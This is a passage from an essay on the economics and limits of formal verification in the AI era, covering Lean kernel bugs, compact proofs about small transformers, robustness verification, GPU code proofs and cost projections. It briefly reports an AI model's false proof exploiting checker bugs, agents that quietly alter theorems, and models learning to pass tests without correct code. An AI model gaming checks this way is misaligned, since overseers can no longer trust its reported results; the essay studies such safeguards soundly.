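The version of nanoda that accepted the proof still had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed about a week before the Lean report. The false proof relied on both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

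Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, argues in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that no independent checker is known to have caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. This weakens the case for independent kernels but doesn't refute it. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used a security model to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Nobody had used these bugs in a published proof, so Paulson's historical claim still holds, but nanoda's results show that a second kernel can catch mistakes in the first.

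### What each safeguard catches

The simplest safeguard is to list the axioms that a theorem relies on:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms surprise   -- lists: shortcut
```

Lean accepts the theorem, but the last line reveals the unwanted axiom and would also reveal any `sorry` in the proof. The comparator tool automates this check and also catches an agent that has quietly changed the theorem. Independent kernels protect against mistakes in the official kernel and against files that bypass it.

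Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small Lean files to see what each kind of check would catch. Six of them were misleading. Listing the axioms exposed two, and checking again with a separate kernel exposed another. The other three passed every automatic check and were exposed only by reading the definitions. Definitions can also easily go wrong by accident. For example, defining a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself makes 1 prime.

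Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports similar results with honest files. The owners of a small website checked 26 Lean files behind the site's mathematical claims. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. For now, I would worry much more about overstated claims than about faulty kernels.

AI has made bugs in proof checkers easier to find. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reports another bug, which the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6. The bug was in Lean's text-handling code, not its kernel, and it made Lean display check marks beside a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

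AI has also made it easier to build better checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude, heavily supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Breitner then used AI to translate it into a Rust kernel, con-ron, and proved that con-ron follows the same method. Con-ron protects against bugs in Lean's compiler and runtime, since Rust is unlikely to have the same ones. A single command now checks a project with the official kernel and four others.

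A kernel doesn't get larger when the proofs do, so the same human effort to make it trustworthy serves everyone who uses Lean. Longer proofs do take more computation to check. In October, de Moura warned that external kernels couldn't yet handle the largest projects, which ranged from 13 million to more than 50 million lines. A month later, con-leche checked the Riemann proof in minutes.

Some Lean users are already proposing libraries of a billion lines. At the same rate, con-leche would need about three hours to check one, which is manageable. But the exported file would be about 3.5 terabytes, and the checker might need nearly 3 terabytes of memory. De Moura's team is therefore working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

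## Proofs about neural networks themselves

The proofs so far have all been about theorems and programs. A trained neural network is much harder to prove anything about, even when its job is very simple. Suppose the job is to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. A programmer would write `if a > b then a else b`. A network can do the same calculation as

b + ReLU(a − b)

where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. But training doesn't produce this tidy version. It starts from random weights and adjusts them until the outputs are nearly right. The result might look more like 0.97b + 1.02 · ReLU(0.99a − 0.95b) + 0.01, with the work spread over dozens of ReLUs.

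Programmers divide a program into functions with separate jobs, so a prover can state a lemma about each function. Nobody chose what each part of a trained network computes, so it isn't clear which lemmas to prove. Most networks have no specification either. People train a network to recognise cats because they can't write down what makes something a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore study tasks simple enough to specify exactly, or they prove weaker properties that don't require such a definition.

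### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task with an exact specification. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and 8,320 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

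The theorem about each network is that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b. Anyone can prove this for b = 0, so the researchers wanted short proofs with b close to the true accuracy. Nearly all of each proof is the arithmetic that computes b from the network's weights, so they measured the proof's length in arithmetic operations.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. Its cost grows as

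vᵏ⁺¹ · k · d

where v is the number of possible values (64), k is how many numbers the network reads (4) and d is the width of its internal vectors (32). This takes about a minute for four numbers. For twenty, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, far too many for any computer. Language models are worse still, because each extra token of text multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary, which can be 50,000.

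The researchers looked for shorter proofs using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a network's weights produce its outputs. The network gives each of its four input numbers a share of its attention, and its output mostly copies the number with the largest share. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. If the input is 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 39s together.

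This structure lets the proof skip most inputs. For the input 5, 17, 40, 39, Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right whenever the 40 and the final 39 appear with only 5s, and whenever they appear with only 17s, it is also right when they appear with both. So the proof needs to consider only inputs with at most three different values, namely the largest, the last and one other. The computation it requires grows as v³ · k², which is no longer exponential in k.

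| Proof | How the cost grows | Estimated operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹ · k · d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | v³ · k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v² · k² + v² · d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | v² · k² + v · d² + v² · d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention and direct path simplified further | v² · k² + v · d + v² · d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

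The estimate for brute force looks high. One run of a network this small takes about 2¹⁶ operations, so checking all 2²⁴ inputs would take about 2⁴⁰. Even by that count, the cubic proof, at 2²⁵ operations, is more than 30,000 times shorter. With 2²⁵ operations, brute force could check only about 500 inputs, which would prove an accuracy of at least 0.003%.

The shorter proofs give weaker bounds. The cubic proof leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, but the network is actually wrong on about 13,000 on average. The last proof in the table is barely shorter than the other sub-cubic ones at this size, because the researchers found no efficient way to handle the part of the network that copies numbers to the output.

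Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and small changes to a strategy could greatly affect the bound. One sub-cubic proof initially gave a bound of only 34.9%. It took the worst value for each of two parts of the network separately, even when this required the same input to have two different values. A correction that reduced this problem raised the bound to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

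These are mathematical proofs, but no proof assistant has checked them. A program computes the bound from the weights, and a written argument shows that the program's answer is valid for any weights, so a retrained network needs no new argument. The researchers used the same strategies on all 151 networks and on 604 others that take number lists of different lengths. In episode 40 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), Jason Gross, who later led the lf-lean project, says that both the program and the argument could go into a proof assistant.

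### How small errors add up

The network's attention depends on a table of 64 × 64 entries, one for each pair of values. The table is so regular that a list of 64 numbers describes it almost perfectly. The table's main component is about 600 times as large as the next one, and the rest looks like noise.

The network works well despite this noise, but a proof must still account for it. Suppose that 10,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their total is usually around 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for a total of 100, and establishing them can take the computation that a short proof is supposed to avoid.

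The attention table is a product of several matrices, and in their experiment Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. The individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became useless.

More layers could make the worst-case error much larger. If each of 30 layers can double an error, an error of 0.001 can grow to about a million. Real networks don't usually amplify errors this much, but someone has to prove that a particular network doesn't.

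### Robustness proofs for larger networks

Most proofs about larger networks concern robustness. A typical theorem is that no small change to the pixels of a particular picture of a cat will change the network's label for it. Stating this theorem requires a correctly labelled picture and a limit on the size of the change, but not a formal definition of a cat.

The usual method, bound propagation, calculates an interval for each value in the network, layer by layer. If a and b are between 0 and 1 in the earlier example, b + ReLU(a − b), then a − b is between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output is between 0 and 1, and adding b gives a total between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats the two appearances of b as unrelated.

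Splitting the proof into cases solves this. If a is at least b, the total is b + (a − b) = a, which is at most 1. If a is smaller, the ReLU gives 0 and the total is b, which is also at most 1. But each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion cases.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Better tools track how each value depends on the original input, which often makes it unnecessary to split the problem into cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a property of an image classifier this way, without any splitting. The classifier's weights took up about 95 megabytes, but the proof needed 4.6 gigabytes of GPU memory,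 mostly for settings that the tool adjusts for each ReLU.

Developers compare their tools at an annual competition, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a test of scalability and speed. The largest network in the previous round was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This is probably close to the largest size the tools can handle for networks not designed with verification in mind. Some of the problems allow changes to only one pixel, so a proof about a network this size can still establish very little.

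The competition's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their creators kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The networks label only about 60% of pictures correctly on a ten-category test. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times as large.

Proofs are possible for much larger networks if the networks are designed with the proof in mind. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers with up to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Suppose such a network gives a positive score to cats and a negative score to dogs. If one run of the network gives a picture a score of 0.5, that is enough to prove that any change to the picture smaller than 0.5 leaves the score positive and the label the same.

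On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the largest version labelled 57.0% of pictures correctly, far fewer than ordinary classifiers do. It was both correct and provably robust on 41.2%. It can resist only tiny changes, which amount to less than a tenth of a brightness step per colour value, on a scale of 255, when spread evenly over a typical picture.

But the share of provably robust pictures rose as the networks grew. In a smaller experiment that allowed larger changes to the pictures, it rose from 22.9% to 30.0% when the researchers made the network four times as wide. The computation needed for each proof grows only as fast as the computation needed to run the network, as symmetric scaling requires. But the method works for only one narrow property and requires a specially designed network.

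Bugs and rounding errors in verification tools are also a concern, because the tools don't usually produce proofs that a small, separate kernel can check. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. Another source of error is that people often run one version of a network and analyse another. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network in Lean so that both tasks use the same definition.

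### Could AI make proofs about behaviour affordable?

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification for AI security, called the compact-proofs work "approximately a negative result" in 2025. The savings were modest even for a toy task and a toy network, so Dougherty expects proofs about real models to require far too many resources. Dougherty also thinks the work was the last good chance to make such proofs succeed before AI becomes very powerful.

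Dougherty seems right about current models, though the formulas alone don't show it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 1,000 tokens, v³ · k² is about 10²⁰ operations, far fewer than training a large language model takes. But the cubic proof works only for one-layer networks without ReLUs or similar functions. Gross explains on AXRP that once a network has such functions, a proof has to cover all the ways they might interact, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

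Gross is more optimistic and said in March 2025 that nothing so far looked like a fundamental obstacle. One plan uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the original network's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof establishes how accurate the original network would be if this description were perfect, then bounds the effect of the description's errors.

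If features interact mainly in pairs, the work grows with the square of the number of features. A million features in a network with 100 billion parameters would take roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-3. An AI company could afford this for an important model. But the proof still has to account for how errors carry through every layer, and it is useless if the final bound is close to zero.

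Most published work since 2024 has had other aims. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up papers and treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Gross says the original project also moved in this direction because proofs were so hard to get. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about single inputs to small regions around them, which is much less than a proof about all inputs. In October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues) still described language model verification as relying mainly on probing and testing.

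A stronger prover could make these proofs much easier to find. People had to study the small transformers, work out what they did and invent a proof strategy for each level of detail. AI agents could do this for many networks at once, with the bound as a score that is hard to cheat. A plausible but wrong explanation of a network leads to a weak bound, just as a wrong proof fails in Lean.

AI is less likely to reduce the time it takes to check a proof. A compact proof is one that is quick to check, however long it took to find, and the check has to use the network's actual weights. A clever prover might find a shorter proof, but only if one exists. If a network has memorized a million unrelated phone numbers, any proof that it gets them all right has to cover every number, because no pattern connects them. If larger models contain more unrelated facts, proofs about those facts will be longer,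 however good the prover is.

A better prover can't supply a missing specification. Gross and colleagues' method works for any measure of performance that someone can define formally, but nobody has formally defined good medical advice.

Changing a network may be easier than proving things about the one that training produces. Gross was advising projects that retrain networks to remove the noise that spoils the bounds. *Spec2Weights* (2026) goes further and certifies networks that a language model writes from a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to turn learned algorithms into ordinary code has a similar aim. These approaches could work well for small, critical components, such as a controller in an aircraft. The lack of a specification would still be a problem for a general-purpose language model.

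### Proving the code that runs the network

A network's weights are data, and GPU programs do the calculations, such as multiplying matrices. GPU programmers call these programs "kernels", but they are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant or the seL4 kernel. They are ordinary code with clear specifications, so language-model provers should help with them as much as with other software.

Proofs about GPU programs need a mathematical model of the language the programs run in. On Nvidia's chips, this can be PTX, a low-level language that compilers produce before the final machine code. An older project, *CUDA au Coq*, defined the meaning of PTX in Coq. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that the start-up SF-Tensor is now formalizing PTX in Lean to prove GPU programs correct.

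The model has to describe thousands of threads running at once. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read 5 before either writes its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. A proof has to rule out every harmful ordering of this kind. Testing may miss the bug because the threads usually run in a safe order.

As with `double`, a slower version of the program can serve as the specification. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a tool that proves an optimized GPU program gives the same results as a simple reference version. Optimized programs often change the order of additions, which can change the result because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The specification therefore has to state which differences are acceptable.

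Demand for these proofs is growing because language models now write many GPU programs. Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProofWright* that these programs often have subtle bugs, and that a model can learn to pass tests without writing correct code. They use language-model agents to verify the programs.

A proof about PTX still relies on the software that translates PTX into the chip's own instructions, and on the chip. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) addresses the hardware. TorchLean doesn't yet have proofs for its GPU code, and its *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* describes testing that code with Nvidia's error-detection tools instead.

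These costs should fall as provers improve, and the results are easy to reuse. A verified program for matrix multiplication works for any network that uses it, and the proof still holds when retraining changes the weights. So the cost of verifying this code depends on how often people change the GPU programs and chips, and hardly at all on how capable the models become.

But none of these proofs concern the network's behaviour. Verifying a GPU program rules out errors in calculating the network's output, which is useful, but the output can still be wrong. Suppose training has left a medical chatbot with weights that make it recommend ten times the safe dose of a drug. The verified program will carry out every multiplication correctly, and the chatbot will still recommend the dangerous dose.

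Proofs about the software around a network can at least limit the damage the network does. Fonseca also reports that Theorem proved isolation properties of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running AI agents, built on xv6, a small teaching operating system. Such a proof can hold for any weights because it concerns what the sandbox allows, not how the network behaves. An agent in the sandbox can't reach files that the rules forbid, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. It can still write bad code or give bad advice through the channels it is allowed to use.

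## Comparing the cases: does the cost of proof fall as fast as software grows?

The table brings the main cases together. "Unpublished" means that nobody has released a figure.

| Artifact | Property proved | Lines of proof | Human time | Machine cost | What people had to supply or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | the C code does only what its specification allows | 27 per line of C | 11 to 20 person-years | negligible | everything |
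| Putnam problems (Eureka) | the stated theorem | no code to compare | almost none per problem | $0.17 per problem | Lean statements of the problems |
| *Logical Foundations* | the Lean translation matches the Rocq original | 36 per line of Rocq | 15 hours, plus building the tools | unpublished | a specification generator and six hard statements |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | the theorem | no code to compare | occasional suggestions over 11 days | very roughly $150,000 to $900,000 | a one-line goal and a published proof |
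| 123 open-source libraries | no crash on any input under 64 MB | 1,600 per line of C for cJSON | unpublished | unpublished | fuzz tests, models of RISC-V and Linux |
| libsignal | messages stay secret even if someone steals a key | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | 26,000 lines of specification and processor model |
| Small transformers | accuracy above a stated level | not measured in lines | unpublished | about 2²⁵ operations per network | the proof strategies |

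The proof-to-code ratios in the column are not comparable, because the cJSON proof is about machine code and mostly concerns code outside cJSON.

Even the seL4 kernel has no single ratio of proof to code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 23 to 1, which is 200,000 lines of proof divided by all 8,700 lines of C. Counting only the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers raises the ratio to 27, and also leaving out software-generated proof lowers it to 22. By 2017, proofs of new theorems and for new processors had raised it to about 60. Machine-written proofs vary even more in length, since Claude shortened the Riemann proof 155-fold in five days.

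Money and human hours are better measures. The closest comparison between people and models uses Isabelle, in which experts on the seL4 kernel wrote about 15,000 lines a year. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle in three weeks to prove a recent theorem about beating the stock market. At the experts' rate, that would have taken nearly seven years. Claude ran on a personal subscription, and Traytel mostly told it to keep going. The comparison favors Claude, because it had a paper to follow and may have used far more lines than an expert would. But Traytel works at a university rather than an AI company, so the result is useful independent evidence that proofs have become much cheaper.

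### A model of the total cost

Let n be the size of the software, f(n) the amount of proof work it needs, and u the price of one unit of that work. Let H be the cost of human work that doesn't get cheaper, such as deciding what the software should do. Then

total cost = u · f(n) + H

Theorem estimated that the speed at which models verify software doubles every two months. Suppose that cost follows speed, so that u halves every two months. Six halvings make proof work 2⁶ = 64 times cheaper after a year. The amount of software that a fixed budget then covers depends on f:

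| How proof work grows | What the same budget covers a year later |
|---|---|
| in proportion to size | 64 times as much code |
| with the square of size | a program 8 times as large |
| threefold for each extra dependency | three more dependencies, but not four |

The threefold rule comes from Theorem's early attempts at *Logical Foundations*. Exponential growth like this would ruin the case for symmetric scaling, but Theorem avoided it by giving the model already verified dependencies.

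The square rule, by which proof work grows with the square of code size, is harder to dismiss. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on securing critical software, applies it to whole programs, using the seL4 kernel as the reference. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, so by this rule it would need 16 million times as much proof work. Even if a team could redo the seL4 proof in eight person-years, Linux would take 128 million person-years.

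SQLite, a database found in most phones, has about 156,000 lines and is one of the essay's suggested targets. The essay's reference figures are 10,000 lines and 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel, which give these estimates for the proof of SQLite:

| | By hand | After one year of the trend | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in proportion to size | 312 person-years | 5 person-years | 4 person-weeks |
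| Work with the square of size | 4,900 person-years | 76 person-years | 14 person-months |

The square rule makes SQLite about 16 times as expensive to verify. If u keeps halving every two months, four halvings would cancel that increase in eight months. For Linux, the square rule adds a factor of 4,000, which would take two years to cancel. At this rate, the rule delays affordable proofs but doesn't rule them out. If progress slows, the delay could become very long.

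The essay described a three- to tenfold speed-up over the next few years as most plausible, and therefore recommended projects well below 500,000 lines. That speed-up estimate now looks too low for finding proofs, at least in mathematics, where the cost per solved Putnam problem fell about 1,400-fold in nineteen months.

Human work limits these savings. Suppose human review makes up 5% of the original cost and never gets cheaper. Then the total can't fall more than 20-fold, even if the proofs are free. After a year, the other 95% has shrunk to about 1.5% of the original cost, so the total is about 6.5%, a 15-fold saving. By then, most of the possible saving has happened, and human review accounts for more than three quarters of the remaining cost.

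### How fast software grows

Good measurements of software growth are rare. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, covered by the news site Infobae, that each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Over about two years, that is roughly a sixfold increase per year, or a doubling every four and a half months.

Anthropic's engineers probably use AI more than almost anyone, so software as a whole is probably growing more slowly. Lines contributed also include rewrites of old code, which don't make a program larger but can break a proof, so they matter for the cost of keeping software verified.

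The next table shows how the cost of proving everything would change in a year if the amount of code grew sixfold.

| Time for the price of proof work to halve | If work grows in proportion to size | If work grows with the square of size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | falls to 9% | falls to 56% |
| 4 months | falls to 75% | rises 4.5-fold |
| 6 months | rises 1.5-fold | rises 9-fold |

If Theorem's estimate is right, the proof work therefore keeps pace with software growth easily when the new code consists of separate programs, and narrowly when it all goes into one tightly connected program. But a halving time of six months, close to METR's long-run doubling time for AI's ability to do long software tasks, would be too slow even for separate programs.

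Human review changes the result more than the choice of f does. If the 5% of human work grows in proportion to the code, the total falls for a year and then rises:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Cost of proofs | 95 | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of human review | 5 | 30 | 180 |
| Total cost | 100 | 39 | 181 |

By the second year, better provers make almost no difference, and the only way to lower the total is to reduce the human review needed per line of code.

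The same models write both the code and the proofs, which complicates the comparison further. Suppose that writing a program takes one million tokens and proving it correct takes twenty million. If tokens become ten times cheaper, a company can write ten times as much code for the same money, but proving all of it still costs twenty times as much as writing it. Cheaper tokens lower the price of each proof, but proofs would still take up the same share of the software budget. That share falls only if models need fewer proof tokens for each token of code.

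Few projects publish figures on the cost of proof. *please measure verification burden* proposes that researchers record the cost of verifying code in tokens or another unit of computation, and describes most estimates of human effort as anecdotes and rough calculations. The nearest substitute is the data from lf-lean, where Theorem's models wrote 1.5 million lines of Lean and seven million lines of proof, including discarded attempts, or about five lines of proof for each line of translation. On the seL4 project, the proof took 20 of the 25 person-years, four times as much effort as everything else. The similarity between the two ratios is probably a coincidence, since one is based on lines and the other on person-years.

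If proofs did cost about five times as much as code, verified software would cost about six times as much as unverified software. Few companies would pay that for an internal web page, but many should be willing to pay it for a program that controls a dam or manages bank accounts.

### More code, larger systems and harder properties

Software can become more complex in several ways, and they affect the amount of proof work very differently. If AI writes ten times as many separate programs, each about as large as before, the proof work grows tenfold. This is the best case for symmetric scaling, especially when all the programs can share a specification.

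Conventional automation already does some of this work. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes Autoharness, a tool that builds a small test for each function in a library written in Rust. The test uses symbolic inputs, which stand for every possible value, and a verification tool called Kani tries to prove that the function never causes errors such as reading memory out of bounds. Autoharness produced 16,748 tests, and Kani verified 11,970 of them, about ten times as many as people had managed in fifteen months. The foundation adds that the results aren't all equally important, since a function that only returns a stored number has very little that can go wrong.

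A larger system is harder to verify than many small ones if its parts depend on each other. Proof tools can also struggle with size. Many of them first turn a program and its specification into a list of statements to prove. According to the June 2026 slides from Lean, doing this inside a proof assistant hasn't scaled so far, in either Rocq or Lean. This looks like an engineering problem. Andres Erbsen, a verification specialist at Google, has reduced it to a minimal example that developers can work on, and one good solution would help every project that uses the tool.

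Properties that are harder to prove are the most worrying kind of complexity. Proving that a database never crashes may take little work, but proving that it never loses data when several users write to it at once needs a much longer specification and new invariants. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the multi-core version of the seL4 kernel remains unverified because researchers lack good methods for reasoning about programs that run at the same time. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. A proof needs invariants that hold for all these orders, though it doesn't have to list them.

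In the model, a harder property has a different f, so a trend measured on no-crash theorems can't predict the cost of proving it. A company could verify ten times as many programs every year and still make no progress on proving that an AI system gives good medical advice, because nobody has a specification for that.

### How reliable is the two-month figure?

Theorem's estimate covers only four months of model releases and measures speed rather than cost. As a rough check, the cost in the Putnam results fell from $240 to 17 cents in nineteen months, which is about ten and a half halvings, or one every 1.8 months. This is surprisingly close to Theorem's figure, although the two come from different proof assistants, companies and kinds of problem.

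Both figures describe how fast old tasks get cheaper, but people usually want to verify new ones. Once a model can prove that a JSON parser doesn't crash, its users will want proofs about databases and browsers. The price of each particular proof could then keep halving while the average price of the proofs people buy hardly changes. This wouldn't refute symmetric scaling, because buyers would be getting more for their money, but it means that a falling price on a fixed test is a poor guide to the total bill.

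The choice of targets probably makes the trend look better too. The 123 libraries already had fuzz tests, and the theorems covered only single-threaded programs. If companies begin with the easiest software, the cost per line will rise when they move on to the rest. If the remaining software is eight times as hard to verify, that adds six months to the wait at Theorem's rate, or three years if costs halve only once a year.

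Anthropic and Theorem also produced most of the figures on verified software, and both benefit if people believe verification is becoming affordable. Outsiders can't reproduce the projected prices without knowing how many tokens and human hours the projects used.

Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* points out that high scores on public tests may partly reflect memory, because models were trained on much of the internet, including old proofs. Galois wants tests that stay secret and record where a model fails, not only whether it succeeds. It says existing tests show that frontier models still struggle to split up problems, find invariants, repair proofs and keep long projects on track.

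That summary seems somewhat too pessimistic. The Fermat agents found tens of thousands of intermediate theorems, and Claude later repaired 5,672 of the proof files for a new version of Lean. But the agents had a published argument to guide them, and mathematical definitions, unlike software, don't change when a customer requests a new feature. A convincing test for software would have models verify a previously unverified program and keep the proof up to date through a year of ordinary changes, and would record the full cost.

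### Writing software that is easy to prove

Most verified programs were expensive partly because people wrote the code before thinking about the proof. Developers can instead choose a structure that keeps the proof short. Theorem notes that ordinary advice about good design also applies to proofs. Simple components have short proofs, and if two components depend little on each other, a team can prove properties of each one separately.

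Suppose a program has 100 components that all read and change the same data. A proof may have to consider 4,950 pairs of components. If each component instead uses the data only through a small verified interface, the proof needs one argument for the interface and one for each component, or 101 in total. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 19,900, but only roughly doubles the number of arguments, to 201, so the square rule describes the first design much better than the second.

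The programming language also matters. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a language built to make verification easier. Programmers write the requirements next to the code, and automatic solvers try to prove them. When the solvers can't complete a proof, programmers have to add hints, such as loop invariants, which most have never learned to write. Dafny's developers have therefore built a tool that uses a language model to supply the hints.

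AI makes it much more realistic to design software this way. A company would once have had to retrain its programmers to use Dafny or Lean, but a model can already write both. A model can also record a loop's invariant as it writes the loop, while the reason for the loop is still in its context, instead of working the invariant out from finished code.

A model may write the same mistake into both the program and the specification, such as a wrong rule for refunds, and the proof will still succeed. This can happen even if the model writes the specification before it is given any code, but a person who reviews the specification may notice the mistake.

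Old software is harder to verify because its developers made their choices long ago. COBOL, a language from 1959 that banks and governments still use, exists in many incompatible versions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a mathematical description of COBOL from the 1990s that its creators said covered only 40% of the language. AI could translate COBOL programs into a language that is easier to verify, but proving a translation faithful would again require a mathematical description of COBOL.

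Replacing old software also works only if people adopt the replacement. Researchers spent about ten years on miTLS, a verified library for encrypted connections, but most applications still use OpenSSL. The two libraries offer different functions, so switching would mean rewriting the applications. Verifying the machine code of existing libraries, as Claude did, avoids this problem.

### Proof systems that don't fit together

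The seL4 kernel's proof is in Isabelle, the proofs about the 123 libraries are in Rocq, and the proofs about libsignal are in Lean. If a phone ran Signal on the seL4 kernel and used one of the libraries to read messages, each part would have a checked proof, but no proof assistant could combine the three into a theorem about the phone. The proofs also use different models of the processor, and the model used for the libraries is of a chip that the phone wouldn't have.

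Researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of C, computer memory, parallel programs and compilers' intermediate languages. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls this "Formal Babel" and describes it as one of the last big obstacles. Galois wants each major language to have a single shared description that covers everything real programs do, along with verified translators between languages and common foundations for the proof tools. Without these, making proofs easier to produce would give us many verified parts but very few verified systems.

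The problem grows with the number of systems. Connecting ten proof systems directly to each other takes 45 translators, while connecting each to a shared standard takes ten. In the cost model, a good standard reduces the work in f, and its users share the expense.

Galois seems right that this problem matters, but AI should make it much easier to solve. One expert and a group of agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, and rocq-dove showed how to check a translation without a person reading it. Writing the translators is the kind of large, precise and tedious task that models now do well. Agreeing on the standards will take longer, because C compilers behave differently in cases that the official definition of C leaves open.

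A mistake in a language's only shared description could affect every proof that used it, so a second, independent description would be worth keeping for important languages.

### The bill for open-source software

Open-source software also raises the question of who pays, since everyone benefits from a safer library but its maintainers often earn nothing from it. In *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, Niplav estimated the cost of having AI find and fix most of the vulnerabilities in such software. The median estimate is $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean is about $140 billion because a small chance of an extremely high cost raises the average.

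The estimate covers finding and fixing bugs, but not proofs, human supervisors, testing equipment or the complicated bugs that arise when several programs interact. In a reply, a formal-methods researcher proposed proving the patches correct, so that suspicious maintainers would need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Niplav liked the idea but expected it to take many more tokens, since earlier proofs had been more than ten times as long as the programs they verified.

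If proofs made everything ten times as expensive, the median would be $19 billion. If that cost then halved every two months, it would fall to about $300 million in a year. Theorem's projection of $134 million for most of the Nix collection falls within Niplav's original range too, but it assumes prices at the end of 2027 and covers only crashes and memory errors. These numbers are far too uncertain to plan a budget with, but they suggest that a government could afford the computing fairly soon if progress continues.

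The researcher who replied doubted that the benefits would justify the cost, because open-source software was already quite secure. The widely used program curl, for example, had only 18 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 2024. Later evidence makes this argument much less convincing. In an update on its security project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real.

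Niplav had also predicted that volunteer maintainers would be overwhelmed, and this seems to have happened. Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* that Anthropic now regards maintainers as a major bottleneck, since finding vulnerabilities has become much easier than fixing them. More money for tokens wouldn't help maintainers directly. With a proof, they wouldn't have to check whether a patch introduces a new memory error, but they would still have to decide whether the patch changes something their users rely on.

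### What people still have to read

The strongest argument against symmetric scaling concerns this kind of human work. Tolmach and Klaus think specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* supports this view with a detailed account of how Claude formalized a cryptographic protocol from a research paper. Most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A full protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean, whereas a theorem in mathematics may take only a few lines to state.

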